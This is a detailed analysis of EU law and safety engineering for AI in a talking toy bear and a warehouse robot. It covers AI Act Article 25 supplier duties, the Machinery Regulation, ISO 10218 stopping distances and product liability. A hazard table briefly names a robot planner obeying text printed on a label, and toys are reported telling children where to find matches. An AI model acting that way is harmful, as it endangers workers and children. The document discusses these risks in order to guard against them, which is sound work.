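Some AI is high-risk because of how it is used, whatever product it is in. Annex III lists these uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as emotion recognition and tools for managing workers.

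The procedure ends here for the warehouse robot, because the amendment moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, and most of the Act doesn't apply to products listed there. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that Article 25, which divides duties along the supply chain, no longer applies to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, as the next section explains, but the articles it must draw on don't include Article 25 either. The robot's integrator can still ask for the model documentation described in the last section, but whether it gets anything more, such as access for testing, depends on its contract. This is strange, because a warehouse robot can hurt someone more seriously than a teddy bear can, yet its maker has a weaker claim to its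 supplier's help.

### Who becomes the AI Act provider

Under the AI Act, the provider of a system is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Article 25 deals with products and with companies that take over someone else's system. The consolidated text is in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*.

Article 25(3) covers products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys. The manufacturer is the AI Act provider of a high-risk safety component if the component goes on sale with the product under the manufacturer's name. The same applies if the component goes into service under that name after the product goes on sale, for example when an update adds speech to an older toy bear.

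Article 25(1) applies to importers, distributors, operators and other third parties. Any of them becomes the AI Act provider of a high-risk system by doing one of the following:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

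A contract can allocate the duties differently in the first case. The text has no such proviso for the other two.

The duties for a general system usually move to an integrator because the integrator changes the system's purpose. Suppose a company sells a general voice assistant for adults, and a toy maker puts it into a teddy bear for three-year-olds. If the new purpose makes the system high-risk, the toy maker becomes the AI Act provider, with duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. The assistant company is then no longer the AI Act provider of that specific system, but it keeps its duties for the version it sells to adults.

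Many integrators start with a bare model instead of a finished assistant. A toy maker that does this turns the model into a system by adding the microphone, standing instructions, filters and voice. It becomes the provider under the AI Act by building the system and selling it under its own name, rather than by changing the purpose of an existing one. It would have the same duties if it had started with a finished assistant, but its claims against its supplier would differ.

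### What the upstream company still owes

Under Article 25(2), a company that loses its role as AI Act provider through one of the three changes above must cooperate closely with its successor. It has to supply the information, technical access and other help that the successor needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment spells out what this includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation good enough for checking compliance with the provider's duties;
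- known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The general documentation duty leaves out failure modes, so the second item is a gain. Access for testing could also be valuable to a toy maker. It might let the company run ten thousand children's questions through a fixed version of the assistant without having its account suspended for suspicious traffic.

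Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the AI Act provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the AI Act provider needs to comply fully. The old text covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The amendment added "AI model" to this list, so a model provider can no longer argue that its model falls outside the list.

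The Act's paragraph requiring a written agreement doesn't list minimum contents, so the terms depend largely on bargaining. Standard API terms are a written agreement, but terms that disclaim all responsibility and specify no information would hardly enable a toy maker to comply. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which a small company could propose to a large one.

| The integrator... | AI Act provider | What the upstream company owes |
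|---|---|---|
| Builds a high-risk system on a supplied model | The integrator | A written agreement under Article 25(4) |
| Sells a supplied high-risk safety component in its own toy | The integrator, as manufacturer | A written agreement under Article 25(4) |
| Gives another company's ordinary system a high-risk purpose | The integrator | Cooperation under Article 25(2), unless that company has opted out |
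| Puts its name on another company's high-risk system | The integrator, unless a contract allocates the duties differently | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |
| Substantially modifies another company's high-risk system | The integrator | Cooperation under Article 25(2) |

The categories can overlap. A company that supplies a finished assistant for a toy may owe both cooperation and a written agreement.

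The amendment also added breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) to the infringements listed in Article 99(4). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger "small mid-caps", it is whichever is lower. A toy maker with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000, and a model provider with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

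Both sides have to make the written agreement, so a regulator could in principle fine a toy maker that has none because its supplier refused to sign. The toy maker should at least keep copies of its written requests and any refusals.

The fines may also not apply to some suppliers. They cover breaches of obligations by "providers and operators", and the Act defines a provider as a company that supplies AI systems or general-purpose models. A company that sells only a narrow speech-recognition model may be neither a provider nor an operator. It would then have a duty under Article 25(4) but face no clear fine for ignoring it.

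### The limits of the open-source exception

Article 25(4) doesn't apply to third parties that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models, so their suppliers still need a written agreement.

This works poorly for downloaded weights. Meta's Muse Glimmer is under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can put it in a toy without telling Meta. Meta can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about, and the licence doesn't require Meta to help with the AI Act. A toy maker that wants help will have to ask. Meta would then know about the high-risk product and find it harder to justify having no agreement.

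The exception may free the supplier of a smaller part from its duties even when that part causes the failure. The plush toy that gave the BBC an unprompted reply about self-harm had probably misheard the reporter. If a toy like that used an open-source speech-recognition model too narrow to count as general-purpose, the model's supplier would have no duties to the toy maker under Article 25(4).

### The opt-out for companies that rule out high-risk use

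The duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) doesn't apply if the original company has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A usage policy seems a natural place to say so, since it binds customers and they can read it before they build anything.

Few of the policies described earlier clearly rule out high-risk uses. Anthropic lets companies build products for minors if they follow extra guidelines, which is almost the opposite of an opt-out. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, which limits how customers may use its models but doesn't rule out high-risk systems. Google's ban on products likely to attract under-18s is much clearer and would probably work against a toy maker, but it wouldn't cover the maker of a medical device for adults. A sentence forbidding any use that the AI Act classifies as high-risk would cover all of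 these cases.

Such a sentence may not be enough if the company's other conduct contradicts it. In the general chapter of its draft guidelines, the European Commission says that a company can't keep its system out of the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its examples or marketing promote them. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all its materials. The Commission wrote this about classification, but the same standard should apply to the opt-out. Otherwise, a company could advertise its assistant to toy makers and then cite its terms to avoid answering when one of them asked about failure modes. Material like Google's case study on Miko's toys would weaken Google's ban.

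The same passage gives companies a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses. If the materials for a general-purpose system don't consistently exclude these uses, the Commission will treat them as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. The company could then carry the full duties for a high-risk system. Its lawyers will want to add an exclusion, which will usually also free the company from helping an integrator that goes ahead with a high-risk use anyway. As a result, integrators could be promised the least help by companies that know a great deal about how their systems fail.

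There is still a fair case for the opt-out. A company that built an assistant for office workers, advertised it to offices and told customers not to put it in toys shouldn't have to run a testing programme for a toy maker that ignored the instruction. A company that honestly excludes toys also gives up toy makers' business.

That may be why the opt-out is in Article 25(2) and not in Article 25(4). The amending regulation's recitals don't explain the difference. Article 25(2) gives a company duties because of what someone else did to its system, perhaps without its knowledge, so it makes sense to let the company refuse in advance. Article 25(4) applies to a supplier whose product is part of the high-risk system, and a supplier that doesn't want the duties can usually refuse the customer. If Article 25(4) had an opt-out, a model provider could keep selling to a toy maker without disclosing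 the model's known failure modes.

On this reading, a model provider can't avoid Article 25(4) by forbidding high-risk uses in its policy while knowingly serving a customer that has one. Schnurr's proposal, discussed in the last section, would let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly forbidding such uses, but the amended text has no such exemption. The case is harder when a customer hides its product from the supplier. Article 25(4) has no express exception for a deceived supplier, though a regulator would have little reason to fine one. Deceiving the supplier wouldn't help the toy maker, because a supplier that doesn't know small children are using its model can't disclose how the model fails with them.

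### When fine-tuning makes an integrator a model provider

An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a model under the Act, with duties such as documentation and a copyright policy. The threshold is the same as in the last section. In July 2025, the Commission set it, as a rule of thumb, at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the integrator can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. Even above the threshold, the integrator's duties as a model provider cover only its own changes.

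A toy maker is unlikely to come close to even the lower fallback threshold. Suppose it trains a model with 30 billion parameters on 20,000 sample conversations of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through these 10 million tokens needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, and the threshold is about 18,000 times that.

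The toy maker is the bear's provider under the AI Act because it sells the bear under its own name. This threshold does not affect that role, which the toy maker has even if it never fine-tunes a model.

Light fine-tuning can also be a substantial modification of a high-risk system already on the market. A change is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A distributor that used a few hours of computing to retrain a batch of high-risk bears to chat about a new film could therefore become their provider under the AI Act.

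This problem is harder with hosted models, because the model provider can replace the model behind every bear overnight. If the toy maker's assessment didn't foresee the new version, the model provider is arguably a third party that has substantially modified a high-risk system. That would make a company such as OpenAI the teddy bear's provider under the AI Act, which would be a surprising result of a routine update. A toy maker can reduce the uncertainty by planning for new versions in its original assessment and describing the tests each must pass.

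### Dates and missing guidance

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers, including documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure by chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of synthetic audio and other content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
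| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

Article 25 is one of the high-risk rules, so a toy maker can't rely on it until August 2028 unless its toy also has an Annex III use. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already protect people equally well, and in those cases it may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 25.

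If a manufacturer lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk product before the rules apply, it can also keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

The Commission's guidelines on classification are late. They were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the Commission didn't publish the draft until 19 May (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Comments closed on 23 July. The compliance company Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. On 24 November, Uuk (2026) covered the Commission's recent work on the Act in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* and mentioned a new draft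 template for impact assessments, but no final guidelines on classification.

Guidance on Article 25 is further behind. The Commission asked companies about roles in the supply chain in an earlier consultation, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission launches public consultation on high-risk AI systems*. It was still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 when it published the classification draft, and the amended Act sets no deadline for them. The guidelines could clarify what "clearly specified" means and whether standard API terms count as a written agreement. Even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

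### The bear, step by step

The bear is a toy, and toys are still in Section A of Annex I, so Article 25 can apply to it. It is less certain whether its AI is a safety component. The European Commission's one example involving a toy is an AI system that recommends music, which it says is not a safety component because a fault would endanger nobody. A fault in a bear that can discuss anything could endanger someone, since other talking toys have told testers where to find knives and matches. The Commission's draft also treats incorrect outputs as failures and counts serious psychological trauma as harm to health.

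The bear's AI is probably a safety component, because the Commission defines endangerment as an increase in hazard, and telling a small child where the matches are fits that definition. The toy maker could argue that the bear's words can't burn anyone unless a child or a parent acts on them. That argument is reasonable for a toy aimed at teenagers but weak for one aimed at three-year-olds. An AI filter that screens the bear's replies could also qualify by its purpose, if the toy maker intends it to protect children's health.

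The toy maker could avoid this outcome with a simpler product. If the AI only chose which of 200 recorded stories to play, it would be very close to the music example.

If the Commission's reading of the toy rules is right, the bear also meets the condition on third-party assessment, even if the toy maker could do the assessment itself. The toy maker is then the AI Act provider, because it sells the AI with the bear under its own name. An online marketplace that only lists the bear is not the provider. A shop that buys unbranded AI bunnies and sells them under its own brand becomes their AI Act provider, unless a contract assigns the duties differently.

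The toy maker uses a hosted model and builds the rest of the system itself, so its claim against the model provider is for a written agreement under Article 25(4). The opt-out doesn't apply to that claim. The toy maker can't fully enforce it until August 2028, but can already use the list in Article 25(2) as a template for what to request.

Other rules apply to the bear now, whether or not it is high-risk. The disclosure rules for chatbots took effect on 2 August 2026 (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*). As the AI Act provider, the toy maker has to design the bear so that people know they are talking to an AI. It must also mark the bear's synthetic speech so that machines can detect it, and the extra time for older systems to comply ended on 2 December. The ban on harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. A bear that tried to sell a subscription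 by playing on a small child's fear of losing a friend would risk breaking it.

If the bear listened for sadness in a child's voice, it would probably also count as an emotion recognition system under Annex III, and the high-risk rules would apply from December 2027, eight months earlier than they otherwise would. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, which can include the way a person speaks, so a bear that only noticed the words "I'm sad" would probably not meet the definition.

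The grace period gives toy makers a reason to launch early. A bear that first goes on sale in July 2028 could stay on the market for years without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. But the toy maker doesn't fully control that design, because the model provider may retire the hosted model. If replacing the model counts as a significant change, the toy maker will have to bring the bear into full compliance on the provider's schedule.

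## Certifying a machine that contains a general model in the EU

The maker of the warehouse robot has an earlier deadline than the maker of the bear. On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. The testing company Intertek points out in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the delay to the AI Act did not move this date.

The Machinery Regulation also gives old designs less protection than the AI Act's grace period does. It protects only individual machines already on the market, so a robot first supplied in February 2027 has to comply even if the company has built the same type for years.

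The bear has no motor or moving parts, so the regulation does not cover it. If a later version had motorized arms, the EU's toy rules would still take precedence for the risks they cover.

### What the manufacturer signs for

The manufacturer is the company that makes a machine, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. A logistics company that builds a robot for its own warehouse also counts. In the case discussed here, the integrator is the manufacturer, so it has to assess the risks, design the robot to meet the health and safety requirements in Annex III, write a technical file and carry out a conformity assessment. It then draws up an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the robot and keeps the file for at least ten years. If it later has reason to believe that its robots don't comply, it must correct, withdraw or recall them.

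By drawing up the declaration, the integrator assumes responsibility for the whole robot, including the planner. In the recitals, the European Union justifies leaving the assessment to the manufacturer by citing the manufacturer's "detailed knowledge of the design and production process". A company that rents a planner has much less of this knowledge than one that designs its own gearbox and control software, and the regulation creates no separate role for the company that trained the planner.

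### When a model provider makes a safety component

A model provider can become a manufacturer under the regulation by selling a safety component, which can be software. The component has to meet all of these conditions:

- its maker designed or intended it to protect people by removing or reducing a risk;
- its maker puts it on the market separately;
- its failure would endanger people;
- the machine could work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

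The robot's planner may well meet the AI Act's wider definition, but it doesn't meet this one, because its provider sells it to plan jobs and the robot can't work without it.

Suppose instead that a model provider sells a vision model for stopping robots when people come near. That product meets every condition, so the provider must complete the same assessment, technical file and CE marking as the maker of a laser scanner. Giving the model away might not remove these duties, because the regulation also covers free supply that is part of a commercial activity. It is less clear whether the regulation covers a model that runs only on the provider's servers, since the rules on supplying a product fit downloaded software better than an online service.

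A general model can do things that resemble a safety function. Hansen and Xu reported that Google's planning model halted a humanoid robot when somebody approached. But Google forbids safety-critical use of the model, so an integrator that relied on it to protect people would be building its own safety function from a product sold for another purpose. If a provider's developer guide recommended the model as an emergency stop, the provider would find it harder to deny that it had intended that use.

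### Whether an outside body has to examine the robot

Part A of the regulation's Annex I lists products that a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state, must assess. The list includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such a safety system built in. For a machine, the requirement covers only the built-in system. An integrator that buys a certified component doesn't need another certificate just for installing it.

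It is unclear whether a model counts as self-evolving once its weights are frozen. A frozen person detector doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, and the recitals exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving". But that exemption is for software programmed only to execute certain automated functions, which is an odd description of a neural network. The recitals also justify outside assessment partly by opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen model still has both. An integrator that wants a learned detector to decide when the robot stops should ask a notified body about this before designing the robot around it.

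The warehouse robot avoids this problem if a conventional controller performs its safety functions. Annex I doesn't list mobile robots with arms, so the integrator does its own assessment of the robot. The laser scanner and the logic unit that acts on its signals are in Part B, where makers can assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. The integrator will usually buy both components already assessed.

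A company can therefore put a robot whose planner is a general model into a busy aisle without any outside body examining the finished machine. This is more worrying when the conventional controller covers fewer of the robot's hazards.

### The papers that come with the arm

The integrator probably buys the arm from a robot maker. An arm with no gripper and no particular job is "partly completed machinery", an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself. Its maker must supply assembly instructions, with the conditions for installing it safely, warnings about misuse that experience has shown might occur, and a procedure for breakdowns and blockages. The maker must also draw up a declaration of incorporation, which lists the safety requirements the arm already meets and states that the arm must not be put into service until the finished machine has its own declaration.

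The model provider has no similar duty to the integrator under this regulation, because a file of weights is not an assembly and so can't be partly completed machinery. A robot that lacks only the software for its intended application already counts as machinery, so its maker can't avoid the manufacturer's duties by leaving the customer to download the planner.

A declaration of incorporation would be more useful for a model than for an arm, because an integrator can find out most of what it needs to know about an arm by measuring it. A model's declaration could list its exact version, the conditions in which the provider had tested it and the failures that customers had already reported.

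### The move to Section B

The European Union's July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Under the earlier text, a machine with high-risk AI would have had to meet the requirements of both the AI Act and machinery law. After the move, the only AI Act provisions that fully apply to high-risk AI in machinery are the classification test in Article 6(1), Article 60a on testing in real-world conditions, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws and set transitional rules. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, apply only to the extent that machinery law has incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

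The Commission has to transfer those requirements by amending Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect these parts of the AI Act:

| Part of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
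| Article 17 | Quality management |
| Article 19 | Keeping automatic logs |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

Parliament and the Council have two months to object to each act and can extend that by two more. The Commission would therefore have to finish the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. It must also consult national experts, probably through its machinery group. That group's April 2026 meeting, minuted in the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), took place just before negotiators agreed on the move.

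Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act, but most of those are also unfinished. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, warn that manufacturers must assess risks even without harmonised standards, using current technical standards and taking account of the state of science and technology.

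### Whether robot makers have lost their supplier's help

The Commission's list leaves out Article 25 of the AI Act, which requires suppliers to help. The Commission probably couldn't add it by this route, because Annex III sets requirements for the design and construction of machines, and a company that only supplies a model does neither.

Moving machinery out of Section A probably changes little for the warehouse robot. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) concludes that AI in machines outside Annex I of the Machinery Regulation isn't high-risk, because those machines don't meet the AI Act's condition on third-party assessment. A robot with a general planner and a conventional safety controller is outside that annex, so its maker would probably have had no claim under Article 25 even if machinery had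 stayed in Section A, and the new delegated acts probably won't apply to its planner.

The rules disadvantage companies that let a learned model perform a safety function. For example, a robot maker might adapt another company's vision model to decide when the robot stops for people. From August 2028, the robot maker will have to meet data quality and accuracy requirements modelled on those in the AI Act, but its supplier will have no duty under Article 25 to disclose the model's failure modes or open it for testing. The robot maker can refuse to buy the model without that help, which may work with a small supplier but is a weak threat against Google or OpenAI.

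A robot maker should still receive general documentation from the provider of a general-purpose model, because Article 53 places duties on those providers, while the amended restriction concerns high-risk AI systems in machinery. That documentation leaves out failure modes, and the supplier of a narrow vision model doesn't have to provide it, so the robot maker has to get the missing information by contract.

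Official commentary does not address this problem. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, says lawmakers aimed to reorganise the obligations, not eliminate them, and that the effect will depend on the delegated acts. Neither EUROGIP nor the UK department mentions Article 25. The department notes that the Commission's original proposal left the Machinery Regulation alone. Lawmakers added the move during negotiations, so they may have overlooked the problem, or they may have thought contracts would be enough.

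### The arguments for and against the move

Supporters argue that one machine should go through one assessment. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) estimates the saving for a typical small or medium-sized company at up to €600,000 in the first year. Such companies make up about 98% of the machinery sector, according to the regulation's recitals. Germany's machine builders' association, the VDMA, insisted on the move and preferred the original law to a halfway solution, which it thought might create even more confusion.

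There is also an engineering argument for assessing the AI as part of the machine. Machine assessors are used to examining the whole machine, including its brakes and guards. Someone assessing the AI separately might study the model's errors in detail without considering that an independent controller makes most of them harmless.

The €600,000 is the lobby's own figure, and a company saves it only if its machine contains high-risk AI. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade expects that relatively few machines do at present. Both the savings and the loss of Article 25 will therefore be rare.

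DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026) defends a broader plan to move every product in Section A, and names the certification industry, civil society groups, trade unions and parts of the Commission among the opponents. The Council of the EU (2026) warned in April that the broader plan would largely exempt the affected sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future, and would make the law more fragmented and less certain. Lawmakers then moved only machinery and set a date for the replacement rules, which answers much of the Council's objection.

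A model supplier's duties still depend on the product its model goes into. A company might sell the same vision model to a medical device maker and a robot maker. If both products are high-risk, Article 25 will require the company to have a written agreement with the device maker but not with the robot maker. There are good reasons for a single assessment, but they don't justify this difference. The Machinery Regulation had no duty for model suppliers, so keeping Article 25 for machinery would not have duplicated anything.

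### Listing the robot's hazards

The integrator starts by defining what the robot is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It then identifies the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and decides which risks it has to reduce. Under Annex III, the integrator must first use design to remove the hazards or make them as small as possible, then add protective measures, and only then warn users about the risks that remain.

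That order rules out the kind of blanket warning that a model provider can put in its terms. The integrator may rely on a warning only for the risk that its design and protective measures can't remove. For the warehouse robot, the result might look like this:

| Hazard | Design | Protective measure | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base hits someone | Low top speed, rounded edges | Scanner and controller stop the base | Someone steps out from behind a rack at the last moment |
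| The arm hits or crushes someone | Arm folds before the base drives | Controller stops the arm when someone comes near | A worker reaches in to clear a jam |
| The gripper drops a tote when power or network fails | Gripper stays shut without power | Controller checks the grip before each lift | Worn gripper pads |
| A tote falls from a high shelf later | Arm can't reach high shelves | On any shelf still in use, a sensor checks each placement | The sensor misses a badly placed tote |
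| The planner obeys text on a label | Planner can call only a few functions | Controller enforces its limits whatever the planner requests | The robot fetches the wrong tote |

The fourth hazard deserves the most attention because a speed limit does nothing to reduce it. A 15-kilogram tote falling from a three-metre shelf would hit the head of someone 1.7 metres tall with about 190 joules of energy. The traditional European test for industrial helmets uses 49 joules, so telling workers to wear helmets would not be adequate.

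Even a low error rate can cause frequent hazards across a fleet. Suppose the planner leaves one tote in 10,000 hanging over an edge, and each robot makes 160 high placements a shift. One robot would make this mistake about once every 62 shifts, and a fleet of twenty about once every three. A sensor that caught 99% of these mistakes would reduce the fleet's rate to about one every 310 shifts. Keeping the arm below the high shelves would remove the hazard completely but reduce storage space. The integrator has to justify its choice between these measures in its technical file.

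Annex III also requires control systems for machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space". This wording may not cover a frozen planner, but the rule is sensible for a general model, which will attempt almost any task described to it. The integrator therefore has to decide what the robot's task is.

### Robot maker and integrator under ISO 10218

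ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, provides more of the engineering detail. Its 2025 edition divides the work into two parts. Part 1 is for the robot maker, here the company that sells the arm. That company builds in functions such as a protective stop, speed monitoring and limits on where the arm can reach. It also has to supply data on the arm's stopping time and stopping distance.

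Part 2 is for the integrator, which combines the arm with a gripper, a load and a workspace. The integrator assesses the complete application, sets the limits, calculates the safe distances and tests the result. An arm that meets every requirement in Part 1 can still be dangerous when it holds a blade. For this reason, the 2025 edition uses the term "collaborative application" instead of "collaborative robot".

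The wheeled base needs its own standard, usually ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks. Following a standard gives the integrator a legal presumption of conformity only for the requirements the standard covers, and only once the EU's Official Journal has listed the European version. The integrator should check that listing before relying on any of these standards.

Neither part of ISO 10218 defines a role for the model provider. The integrator has to assess the planner like any other component, but the planner comes with nothing comparable to the stopping data that the arm maker must supply.

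### Inside the independent safety controller

An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. People walk in the robot's aisles, so it needs these devices. A typical system has a safety-rated laser scanner near the floor, sensors that measure wheel speed, a logic unit and brakes.

The scanner monitors a protective field around the robot, and the logic unit enlarges the field as the robot speeds up. If anyone enters the field, the unit cuts the drive power and applies the brakes. Springs hold the brakes closed and electricity holds them open, so a power failure also stops the robot. Two separate channels carry each safety signal, and the unit stops the robot if the signals differ. The planner can request a lower speed or another route, but it cannot change the field or the speed limit.

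Annex III supports this separation. It requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits in a way that creates a hazard. A lost network connection must not cause the machine to drop what it is holding. An emergency stop button must back up other protection, not replace it. Anthropic's usage policy also requires independent limits.

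Engineers grade such controllers by how often they fail dangerously. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, a common target for a robot's protective stop is performance level d, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Engineers can calculate this rate for a scanner and a logic unit from the failure rates of their parts and how the channels check each other.

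No comparable calculation exists for a general model, so the integrator would have to test it. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours takes about three million hours of testing without one. A hundred robots running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and the test would have to start again with each new version of the model.

Annex III also provides for a remote supervisor where relevant. The supervisor may stop the robot, restart it or move it to a safe position, and the robot must not be able to run while this supervisory function is off. The regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent", so the supervisor apparently doesn't have to watch continuously. The controller must perform its safety functions by itself even when the supervisor is giving orders.

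### How far away the robot has to stop

The size of the protective field comes from a formula in ISO/TS 15066, an older specification for robots working near people, which ISO absorbed into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218:

S = H × (R + T) + V × R + B + A

S is the distance at which the robot must detect the person. H is the person's walking speed, which engineers set at 1.6 metres a second if the robot doesn't measure it. R is the time between the person entering the field and the start of braking, and T is the time the robot then takes to stop. V is the robot's speed and B is its braking distance. A allows for things like an outstretched arm and scanner measurement errors. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the person and the robot move straight towards each other.

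Suppose the robot drives at 1.5 metres a second and slows evenly to a stop in one second, covering 0.75 metres while braking. The table compares a stop triggered by a safety controller that reacts in 0.1 seconds with one that waits two seconds for a hosted model. It leaves out the allowance, assumed to be the same for both.

| | Safety controller, 0.1 s | Waiting for a model, 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks | 1.6 × 1.1 = 1.76 m | 1.6 × 3 = 4.80 m |
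| The robot drives before braking | 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 m | 1.5 × 2 = 3.00 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.75 m | 0.75 m |
| Distance needed | 2.66 m | 8.55 m |

Each extra second of waiting adds 3.1 metres to the clear floor a robot needs. A robot that needs 8.55 metres would spend much of a busy shift standing still, and it couldn't see that far around the end of a rack.

Driving more slowly would not fix the design, because a person walks 3.2 metres in two seconds, which is already more than the total distance needed with the safety controller. With that controller, slowing down works very well. At 0.3 metres a second and the same rate of braking, the robot needs only 0.54 metres, so it can creep past a worker at a packing table instead of stopping.

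The two-second figure is also optimistic. The formula uses the longest possible reaction time, not the average, and a hosted model has no guaranteed maximum. A reply that took ten seconds would require a distance of 33.35 metres. If the integrator can't set an upper limit on the reaction time, it can't calculate a safe distance, however good the model is at recognising people.

The planner can still choose emptier aisles or slow down early, which would make the robot more pleasant to work beside, but the integrator can't take this into account when calculating the protective field.

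### Changes that require a new certificate

Anyone who substantially modifies a machine in the course of business takes on the manufacturer's duties for it and must repeat the conformity assessment for the affected parts. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

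The logistics company could meet this definition by raising the robot's top speed. At 2.5 metres a second, with the same rate of braking, the robot needs a protected distance of 5.16 metres instead of 2.66. If the existing scanner can't cover that distance, the company has to add another scanner and alter the safety controller, which makes it the manufacturer of the modified robot.

A new version of the planner is less likely to count as a substantial modification. If it misplaces more totes, the risk increases, but the integrator may be able to respond by removing high shelves from the planner's list of destinations, without changing the safety controller. If the only remedy were a new protective device connected to that controller, the model provider would arguably have made a substantial modification by switching versions on its own servers.

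As with the bear, the integrator can largely prevent that dispute by planning for new model versions in its original risk assessment, which, according to the recitals, should cover foreseeable software updates. For the robot, the tests of a new version could be a fixed set of shelf placements and blocked jobs. This only works if the model provider announces the change and keeps the old version running until the tests are finished, and the Machinery Regulation doesn't require the provider to do either.

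## Who pays for an injury under EU product liability law

If a tote falls on a warehouse worker, the worker may be able to claim compensation even if the integrator certified the robot correctly. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will soon replace the EU's 1985 directive on such claims. Under both directives, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its defective product, even if it took every reasonable care. The new directive expressly extends this rule to software.

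Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026, a date set by a recent correction, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a toy maker supplied a bear to an EU shop by that date, the 1985 rules apply, even if a parent buys it later and it injures a child in 2028.

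Germany's parliament passed the necessary law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Many other member states looked likely to be late when the law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in the second half of 2026, less than four months before the deadline. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Italy, Poland and the Netherlands had drafts, France had not published one, and Spain had made no known public progress. Some of them may have caught up since. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

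If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't rely directly on the directive in a claim against a private company. The state's courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, which may leave it unclear for a while how the law applies to a hosted model.

### Which injuries and products count

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, and not for property they use exclusively for work. The worker can therefore claim for medical costs and lost wages, but the logistics company can't claim for the crushed goods in the tote. A child frightened by the bear would need a medically certified condition to claim. A leak of the bear's recordings would not by itself justify a claim under the directive,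 though data protection law might allow one.

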